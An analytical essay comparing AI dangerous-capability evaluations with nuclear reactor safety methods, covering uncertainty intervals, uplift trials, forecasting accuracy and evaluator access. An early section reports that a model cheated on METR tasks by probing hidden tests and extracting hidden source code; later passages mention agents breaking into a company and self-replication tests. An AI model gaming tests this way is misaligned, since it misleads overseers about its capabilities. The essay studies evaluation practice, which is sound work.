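Tasks that take humans longer may not be harder for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty vary freely with human time and found that it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Difficulty therefore increased much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time. This means a threefold margin in human time below a threshold can be a large margin in difficulty in one part of the scale and a tiny one in another.

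### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

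| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Assuming 2,000 working hours a year, the second interval runs from less than two working days to nearly six years. It is so wide partly because METR had no results for several of its most informative long tasks after discarding the attempts that involved cheating.

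The first interval includes only the uncertainty that remains after someone decides to count cheating as failure, so it is less useful than it looks. Both of the other estimates lie outside it. If an analyst thought there was even a 10% chance that counting cheating as success was right, the 95% upper value would be far beyond what the test can measure. More attempts would narrow each interval but wouldn't settle which one to use.

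The right scoring rule depends partly on the threat. A model that finds a way to read hidden source code has shown some of the skill a hacker needs, so scoring the attempt as a failure could understate a cyber risk. For automated AI research, the same attempt is little evidence of whether the model could have done the assigned work. An analyst who wants an upper bound might count every such attempt as a success, but this would give an estimate of over 270 hours from a test that METR considers unreliable above 16 hours.

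METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The judgment may well be correct, but the trend is weak evidence against a model departing from it, which is the possibility that worries evaluators most.

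The same measure had given a usable answer seven months earlier, when METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk. METR put the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. An error of a factor of two in either direction did not matter much, because even the upper end was below six hours.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports the results. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An interval calculated from coding tasks, however narrow,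 would not have predicted either result.

### Whether the nuclear method carries over

Best estimate plus uncertainty needs more than a formula for intervals. AI evaluators have a version of each ingredient, but most are much weaker.

| Ingredient | Reactor engineers | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| A model that links inputs to outcomes | Computer codes based on the physics of heat and water | Curves fitted to test scores |
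| Distributions for the inputs | Measurements for many of them | A few records of past gains, often from weaker models |
| Experiments that reveal the model's errors | Test rigs of several sizes, including a small working reactor | Proxy tasks and simulated networks |
| A stable subject | Plants that run for decades | A new model every few months |
| A limit in the same units | 2,200 °F | Usually a description in words |

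Unlike reactor engineers, who must simulate the accident, AI evaluators can run the actual model thousands of times. They can therefore measure how often it solves a given task under given conditions without a theory of how it works. But they need such a theory to extrapolate from those conditions to an attack on a real target, with real defenders and an attacker whose methods they don't know.

When reactor engineers extrapolate from a small test rig to a full-sized reactor, they know from physics which equations should still hold and can look for effects that change with size. METR's curve describes how success has fallen with task length on tasks up to about 30 hours, but nobody has a comparable theory of why the curve should keep the same shape at 300 hours.

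The lack of a theory also makes it harder to recognize when an estimate leaves something out. Thermal conductivity degradation surprised engineers, but they could measure it, add it to their codes and recalculate the temperature. When AISI found that recent models benefited far more from large token budgets than older ones did, it could measure the new gains but had no equations to predict what the next generation would gain.

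Ziosi and colleagues note that recent proposals borrow established risk-management methods from nuclear power and aviation, but that such methods are still used comparatively little for frontier AI. More practice would probably help with input distributions and records of past errors, but it would not supply a physical model.

An AI developer that gives up on quantifying the uncertainty can use fixed allowances instead. Researchers compared the allowances in Appendix K with years of experiments, but they have not done this for the allowances an AI developer would use.

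### Why random sampling does not bound an attacker

Suppose an evaluator copies the nuclear procedure. She lists 1,000 methods of eliciting a model's hacking ability, tries 59 at random and reports the highest score. She can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of the methods on her list would score no higher.

Suppose that 990 of the methods give scores between 30 and 50, and the other ten give 80. There is a 55% chance that her 59 methods include none of the ten and she reports at most 50. Her answer is probably correct as a tolerance limit, since at least 95% of the methods are likely to score no higher, but an attacker who knows one of the ten gets 80.

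A tolerance limit suits a reactor accident, where nothing pushes the outcome towards the highest temperature, but it is less suited to an attacker, who looks for the rare method that works best. To be 95% sure of trying the single best of the 1,000 methods on the list, the evaluator would have to test 950 of them.

A search by many attackers has the same effect even if none of them is clever. Suppose testers try n methods and attackers try N, all drawn independently from the same large population. If there are no ties, each of the n + N methods is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the attackers find a better one than the testers is:

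N / (N + n)

If testers and attackers each make 59 tries, with equal skill and access to the model, the chance that the attackers get the best result is 50%. If the attackers make 1,000 tries in total against the testers' 59, the chance is 94%. The testers can improve their odds with more skill or better access, but the tolerance limit doesn't measure either advantage.

An AI evaluator could search for the strongest elicitation method and then calculate the sampling error for that method, just as reactor analysts search for the most damaging pipe break before they sample the other inputs. If the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with the best of several harnesses, she could report a success rate of 7% to 65% with that harness. That interval would cover chance variation in the ten attempts, but she would need a separate allowance for the possibility that she missed a better harness.

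She should also use one set of attempts to choose the harness and a separate set to measure its score. If she tries 20 equally good harnesses ten times each and reports the highest score, that score will be too high because of luck. An analyst who wants a conservative bound may accept this error because it overstates the danger, but the score is no longer a best estimate.

### Numerical confidence in a safety case

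Developers could also estimate the probability that their whole safety argument is correct. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applying Assurance 2.0 to part of the cybersecurity template by Goemans and colleagues. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building safety cases that includes a systematic search for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the argument.

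Their fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. They combined the confidence in each component in two ways:

- The product method multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the components are independent. For 95% confidence overall, each needs 0.95^(1/7), or 99.3%.
- The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances of error. If the total can't exceed 5%, each component can have a doubt of only 5%/7, or 0.7%, which again means 99.3% confidence.

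A full safety case would have many more components. If it had 30 equally uncertain ones, each would need about 99.8% confidence. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could justify even 99.3% for claims that depend on judgments about the future, such as how attackers' methods will improve.

The requirement would be easier to meet if a developer had several arguments for the same claim. Two independent arguments that are each 80% likely to be sound give a 96% chance that at least one is. In practice, both might rely on the same elicitation work, and an error there would defeat both. A developer could also make a weaker claim, which it might be able to hold with more confidence. For example, it could argue that the chance of a model causing cyber damage above a stated amount is at most 1%, rather than that the model poses no cyber risk.

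Barrett and colleagues compare this kind of confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If her forecasts of sun have been right 19 times out of 20, people can have 95% confidence in the next one. AI developers have written few safety cases, and mostly for models that have since been replaced, so no such record exists.

Someone therefore has to estimate the probabilities by judgment. To make this step reproducible, Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of human experts in a Delphi process, a structured way of collecting and combining expert estimates. Another team can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning, which is harder with human experts. But repeating the procedure can also reproduce its errors, and in SaferAI's work on cyberattacks, language models gave narrower ranges than human experts did.

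Barrett and colleagues still recommend trying to assess confidence, because producing the numbers can improve the safety case. Suppose a developer is 99% confident in each of six components and 80% confident in a seventh, which gives 75% overall. Becoming certain of the first six would raise the overall figure only to 80%, while raising confidence in the seventh to 95% would raise it to 89%. The developer should therefore work on the seventh component, even if its true figure is 70% or 85% rather than 80%. Developers can use rough numbers like these to choose what to investigate, even when the numbers are too rough to justify a release.

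Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR used rough numbers in November to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's index of test results gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3, and warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

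The wider range is a judgment rather than a calculation. It probably reflects the uncertainty more honestly than the statistical interval alone, and it is far more informative than "AI is speeding up research". But readers can do little to check it, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

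## How test-based estimates compare with real-world outcomes

Reactor engineers tested their computer codes against experiments and recorded the errors before relying on them. AI evaluators have no equivalent test rig, but they can compare their estimates with trials in which people attempt part of a dangerous task with and without a model, with forecasts that are now old enough to score, and with a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into a real company during a test. These comparisons have revealed both overestimates and underestimates.

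### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best check so far on tests of AI models' biological ability is a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped lab. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading language models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off.

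The participants worked on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had submitted them.

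Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

| Success with models divided by success without | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, using data from every task | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first row provides very little evidence because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they observed without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed roughly 320 people in each group.

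They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, which gave the other two rows. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but other results also suggest a modest benefit. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

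The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. Starting from 6.6%, an analyst making a best estimate could multiply by 1.32 and expect about 9% of novices with models to complete the core tasks. An analyst setting a conservative bound could multiply by 2.35 and assume 16%. Both figures apply only to novices using mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

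### Tests on a screen and work at a bench

The same generation of models helped novices much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies used different people, tasks and measures, so the ratio between their results isn't meaningful. The contrast is still large, and a difference in model generation can't explain it.

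Some of the drop from test scores to real-world results occurs before anyone enters a lab. On a test of practical virology, experts averaged 22% and novices with models 28%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models scored 55 to 61% by themselves. Some of those models are newer than the ones the novices used, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models often did better alone than with a novice. An evaluator who uses a model's own score to estimate what a novice can do with it will probably overestimate the novice.

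*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyzed transcripts from the trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. For instance, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, while a 2026 model got both right. On this account, the models' weakness was part of the barrier for novices, and that part is already shrinking. Failure in the lab is usually attributed to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. If that is the main barrier, better models may not help novices much.

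Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that lab inexperience is a poor safeguard against misuse because the simplest route needs only basic skills. They base this on their own years in laboratories, not on a trial, but one result from Hong and colleagues' trial supports it. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing cells hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

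AISI's evidence is also less reassuring. Non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for the task of growing cells. AISI has published few details of its laboratory studies, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

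A model's test performance carries over to real-world outcomes more directly when no novice has to do the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote scripts for a laboratory robot, and in three experiments the robot assembled the intended DNA. This evidence covers one model and one kind of task, but it suggests that an estimate based on novices doing the lab work by hand could be too low for an attacker who has a robot.

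### Trials of newer models

A finding of no effect can go out of date quickly. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two older studies in which language models made no statistically significant difference to people's planning of biological attacks. Much later, Zhang and colleagues measured large gains in on-screen tasks. No laboratory trial of 2026 models on the scale of Active Site's seems to have been published yet.

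The AI company Reflection came closest in November, with a trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work. Reflection says that, given the small sample and one large outlier, it can conclude only that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is too strong, because a small sample is a reason to remain unsure, and comparing two models can't by itself show how much either adds to an ordinary internet search. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

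RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial that ended in January 2026 and had 157 participants. The participants worked on cybersecurity challenges, so even this trial used a substitute for real attacks.

Speed is the main obstacle to relying on trials like Active Site's. Four new frontier models came out while that trial was running, according to a METR post (2026) by one of its co-authors. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The co-author proposes relying on quick tests most of the time and running such trials about twice a year to check whether those tests still predict anything. The trials would then serve the same purpose as the reactor experiments. The plan works only if developers can still tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, so it would not protect anyone from a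 model whose weights are already public.

Nobody knows whether the trials overestimate or underestimate what a real attacker could achieve. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, get better at using the models, and use tools that others build later.

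### Hacking tests and real networks

In hacking, the model works on real software both in tests and in the world, so test results have less room to differ from real-world outcomes. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, getting past the defenses of a working company. Before then, an analyst might reasonably have marked down a model's score because simulated networks often have no active defenders, but a large markdown is now harder to justify.

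But one break-in shows only that the ability can transfer. Estimating how often a model with a given test score would get into a real company requires a count of all attempts on similar targets, including failed ones, which rarely become public. Like a single success in a capability test, the incident therefore sets only a lower bound.

Results on other digital tests may transfer less well to real conditions. Between 2023 and 2025, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% on 11 AISI tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI still thought models were unlikely to copy themselves in real conditions, because the tests are simplified and a real attempt would require several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If an attempt took five steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, it would succeed about 8% of the time.

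### What forecasters got wrong

Someone who thinks test scores exaggerate the danger can use judgment to discount them. Whether this helps depends on how accurate such judgments are, and the Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting evidence on their accuracy.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) about AI and other long-term risks. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress on MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading). Judging by recent benchmark results, the institute thinks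 the median expert on its current panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
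| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate estimates despite knowing the most about the work, though with only 17 of them this could be chance. Much of their error came from greatly overestimating what novices could do with the internet but no AI.

People don't always underestimate test scores and overestimate practical effects. The blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions in December 2024 for the end of 2025 that were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. Revenue is a crude measure of usefulness, but it is a real-world outcome. An analyst therefore can't fix a capability estimate by always adjusting it in the same direction.

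### Errors about capability and errors about consequences

The laboratory forecasts were about capability. An analyst can be right about that and badly wrong about the harm that follows.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, another study by the institute, asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached several capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which the Hindustan Times says the latest models can do.

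The laboratory result changed opinions much less. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% when they learned how the novices had done. Nearly half of those who answered the second survey did not change their estimate. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which models made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median rose only to 0.7%. They apparently saw novices' laboratory skill as one of several things an outbreak depends on.

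These risk estimates are almost impossible to check, because ten years without such an epidemic would hardly favor one over the other. The chance of going that long without one is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%.

Safeguards make it harder to compare test-based estimates with real-world outcomes. If a developer restricts a model and no attack follows, either the restriction worked or the model was never dangerous. Capability estimates don't have this problem, since the developer can retest a restricted model with better methods. A record that compares bounds with best estimates should therefore start with capability.

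### Predictions that researchers could score

In the hacking example, the best-estimate analyst put the model's capability at 50, with a 95% upper value of 58, and the bounding analyst put it at 70. A later retest could show who was closer if both had specified the attacker, test, token budget and date.

Counting misses is not enough, because an analyst who always answers 100 will never miss. Parry and colleagues used a type of scoring rule that also penalizes predictions for being needlessly far from the truth. A simple version for a 95% upper value U and a later result y is:

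penalty = 0.05 × (U − y) if y is at or below U

penalty = 0.95 × (y − U) if y is above U

| Later result | Penalty for 70 | Penalty for 58 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 65 | 0.25 | 6.65 |

Suppose every retest scored either 50 or 65. The bounding analyst would have the better average if more than about 9% of retests scored 65. The argument between the two analysts would then depend on how often such surprises happen, which a record could show.

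The record of predictions would have to be long. An analyst whose upper values are too low 10% of the time, rather than the claimed 5%, still has a 12% chance of making 20 independent predictions without a miss. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% would take 59 predictions without a miss. Reactor analysis uses the same number for the same reason. Several developers would therefore have to pool their predictions, including those for models they had cleared.

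A few usable predictions already exist. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in 2026 for near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon. Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that if someone repeated the laboratory trial, 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77 people, those rates mean about five and about eight successes, so a repeat of the same size could reveal a large error but could not distinguish between the two predictions.

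## Developers' incentives and trust in their estimates

Developers run most of the capability tests on their own models, and a result above a threshold can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. A developer therefore has a reason to prefer a low estimate, and it can get one without inventing data, whether it reports a conservative bound or a best estimate. This affects how far outsiders can trust a number they can't check, though it doesn't show that any company has lowered its estimates this way.

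### Ways to get a low estimate

Under a fixed margin, the developer gains by eliciting less. If the rule adds 30 points to the measured score, every point the testers fail to elicit lowers the final figure by a point. The developer could do this by using a simple harness, setting a small token budget or giving its testers one week instead of four. Each of these choices has an innocent explanation, such as a deadline.

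A regulator could reward effort by requiring a margin of 30 points after a basic test and only 15 after a thorough one. But the developer benefits from choosing the thorough test only if it raises the score by less than 15 points, and the regulator doesn't know how large the increase will be when it sets the margins.

When an evaluation uses best estimates, the developer can choose favorable data. In the invented record of 12 earlier models, the 95% upper value for the next model's gain was about 15 points. If the developer leaves out the two largest gains as unrepresentative, the upper value falls to about 10. A new model that scores 47 then has an upper value of 57 instead of 62 and stays under the threshold of 60.

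A developer can also report too narrow a range. With a best estimate of 50, the upper value stays below 60 if the standard deviation is no more than about 6 points. An analyst who privately believes the standard deviation is 8 could report 6, and no one could use the record to prove him wrong. If 12 past models gave a standard deviation of 6, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 10.

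Sometimes a company gains from a high estimate instead. When it announces that its model might be an expert hacker, it also advertises the model's power to customers and investors. The announcement can also support strict rules, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. If the required tests cost $5 million per model, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. Conservative bounding makes such claims easier to make, because a company needs little evidence to say "we cannot rule it out." A company's willingness to put itself at a disadvantage is one sign that it is sincere, as when OpenAI restricted its own work on GPT-6 Astra.

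### One model that passes under both methods

Suppose a company's engineers test a model with three harnesses. It scores 28 with a simple one, 40 with a standard one and 52 with an unpublished one they built themselves. They think a skilled attacker could build one like the third. The threshold for stronger safeguards is 60, and the managers want to avoid them.

Under the fixed-margin rule, the company reports 28 and adds 30 points. Under the best-estimate rule, it reports 40, calls the third harness experimental and leaves it out. It then uses 10 points of expected gains and a standard deviation of 5, as in the original hacking example.

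| | Fixed margin | Best estimate plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 28 | 40 |
| Added for missed ability and uncertainty | 30 | 18 |
| Result | 58 | 58 |
| Result using the third harness | 67 | 61 |

The last row uses assumptions that favor the company. The score of 52 already includes better prompting and tools, so the fixed margin adds only the 15 points for fine-tuning and later progress. The best estimate adds 4 points of expected gains and assumes that the third harness removed all uncertainty about prompting. The model still exceeds the threshold under both methods.

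Someone who only reads the two reports will find no errors in the arithmetic. If she can run the model herself with the standard harness, she will get 40 and see that the first report is wrong, since 40 plus 30 is 70. But the same check will seem to confirm the second report, which gave a score of 40.

To catch the second, she needs either a record of every test the company ran or enough time and access to build a better harness. The record has to be complete. If 10 of the company's 200 runs used the third harness and she reads 20 runs at random, she has a 34% chance of missing all 10. If the company picks the 20, she may not see any of the 10.

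### How the NRC checked realistic calculations

Reactor owners also had money at stake. When the NRC announced its 1988 rule (Federal Register, 1988), it acknowledged that the old method unnecessarily restricted some reactors and made electricity more expensive. Nineteen commenters from the nuclear industry supported the change. An anonymous insider objected that industry experts would be afraid to comment, but the NRC dismissed this because the writer gave no specifics. Another critic argued that the rule was illegal because its only purpose was to save money. The NRC replied that it also expected substantial safety benefits, though they were hard to quantify.

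The NRC could check the owners' calculations itself. Owners had to document their methods and state their simplifying assumptions so that the agency could judge whether the assumptions were reasonable. The agency also had its own computer codes. After twenty years of experience, it had concluded that the most effective way to review a company's method was to do an independent analysis with a different one. It developed its own method for estimating uncertainty partly to audit what owners submitted, and it did not require owners to copy that method.

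Outsiders also reviewed the NRC's method. The agency's advisory committee and a second group of experts were generally favorable, but both noted that nobody had yet demonstrated the method for small breaks or for an entire large break, and some reviewers doubted that anyone could. The NRC issued the rule anyway and promised to finish the demonstration before it had to review the first applications.

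Much of the experimental evidence was public. The NRC published a compendium of the research that anyone could buy or inspect, and more data were coming from full-scale tests. The first of these, on emergency water that escapes before reaching the core, showed a larger margin than researchers had expected from tests on small rigs.

The agency also wanted it to be clear who was responsible for each calculation. One commenter suggested that suppliers of replacement fuel be allowed to reuse other companies' analyses. The NRC refused because, if someone later found an error, it would be hard to tell who was responsible for it. An AI developer that relies on another company's assessment of a similar model could cause the same confusion.

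### The duty to report errors

Even a good method may contain mistakes that no one notices at the time. Under section 50.46, an owner who finds an error in an approved model, or changes the model, must estimate the effect on the peak cladding temperature. The eCFR text sets these deadlines:

| Effect of the error or change | What the owner must do |
|---|---|
| 50 °F or less | Report it at least once a year |
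| More than 50 °F | Report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action |
| The result no longer meets a safety limit | Propose immediate steps to comply |

Smaller errors count toward the 50 °F total, and they can't cancel out. If one correction raises the temperature by 40 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F, the total is 70 °F, so the owner must report within 30 days.

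Commenters had asked the NRC to let such errors offset one another, to require prompt reports only for errors that made a plant look too safe, and to raise the trigger to 100 °F. The NRC rejected all three requests, reasoning that a large error in either direction raises doubts about the whole model. It did raise the trigger from 20 °F to 50 °F, and admitted that its choice of 50 °F was "largely judgmental".

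The duty to report begins only when someone finds the error. In the fuel conductivity case, about two years passed between the NRC's first warning and Westinghouse's estimate of the effect.

A similar rule for AI might require developers to report promptly whenever new findings changed a model's assessed capability by more than 5 points in total, counting increases and decreases alike. If a better scaffold added 12 points and a corrected scoring error removed 10, the total would be 22. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers to keep their Model Reports up to date and report serious incidents without undue delay. It has no equivalent of the 50 °F trigger, so developers have more room to decide which evaluation errors matter.

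### Access under European and Californian law

The EU code also requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of a released model, including a version with few safeguards if one exists. Models that are at least as safe as one already assessed are exempt. With this access, an outsider can repeat a test and look for a better harness, although the model is already on the market by then.

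The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can request documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The power to evaluate models is the closest AI counterpart to the NRC's independent codes, but its value depends on the Commission having enough skilled staff and using it.

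California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication. According to Stelling and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. What counts as a violation remains legally unclear, and vague policies make it harder to prove one. For example, if a policy says the company "may consider" a pause, the company can decide against pausing without violating the policy.

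Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from older high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and seven of the 12 companies got zero for internal audit. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than its framework promises.

### What reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports can do

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge the conclusion. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

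Reviewers in this process get a nearly complete copy of the report and are asked to comment within 30 days. They assess its evidence and reasoning and may publish their criticisms if they don't reveal confidential information. The policy does not promise them access to the model. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

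A careful reader can still find many problems in a developer's report. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on that evidence alone.

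METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own evaluations. It could tell from the report that the argument was weak, but it needed other evidence to judge whether the conclusion was true.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. More than 100 researchers and others then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to control what they publish, have no other significant business with the companies and receive no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for each company to use several evaluation organizations and let them explain where they disagree.

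Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Going by that description, a company might keep the pledge by hiring an auditor who reads documents but never tests a model. The accord is also voluntary, so a company can leave without penalty.

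Anthropic announced its first arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They should therefore be able to repeat many of Anthropic's tests and look for results it didn't report. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't block METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly.

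Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. This restriction is important because capability estimates matter a great deal for those weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

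OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. METR may set its own priorities and run its own elicitation experiments on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

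These first assessments are about alignment and safeguards. METR's experiments, for example, test for misaligned behavior, so they won't necessarily show whether OpenAI underestimated a model's ability to help with hacking or biological weapons.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' access under the EU code | Repeat tests on released models |
| The Commission's powers | Repeat tests, if the Commission uses them |
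| METR at Anthropic | Read internal evidence and probably repeat tests |
| METR at OpenAI | Run new tests for misaligned behavior in one large training run |
| Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Read the evidence |
| White House accord | Depends on each company's arrangement |
| California's SB 53 | Read published policies |

Access is only one requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, whereas a reactor owner cannot choose its regulator. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, and warns that this work may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when they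 make decisions. For example, an evaluator could try to disprove the claim that "skilled attackers with a $10,000 budget would score below 60."

### Whether realism has to be earned

The 1988 rule suggests one way to deal with these incentives. Because Appendix K remained available, only owners who wanted the benefits of a realistic calculation had to defend their estimate of its uncertainty. AI developers could likewise use a fixed allowance until outsiders had checked their tests and records of past errors, so the companies that benefited from realistic estimates would have to supply the evidence for them. Best estimates also give a developer more ways to mislead, because it can choose a favorable distribution as well as a weak test.

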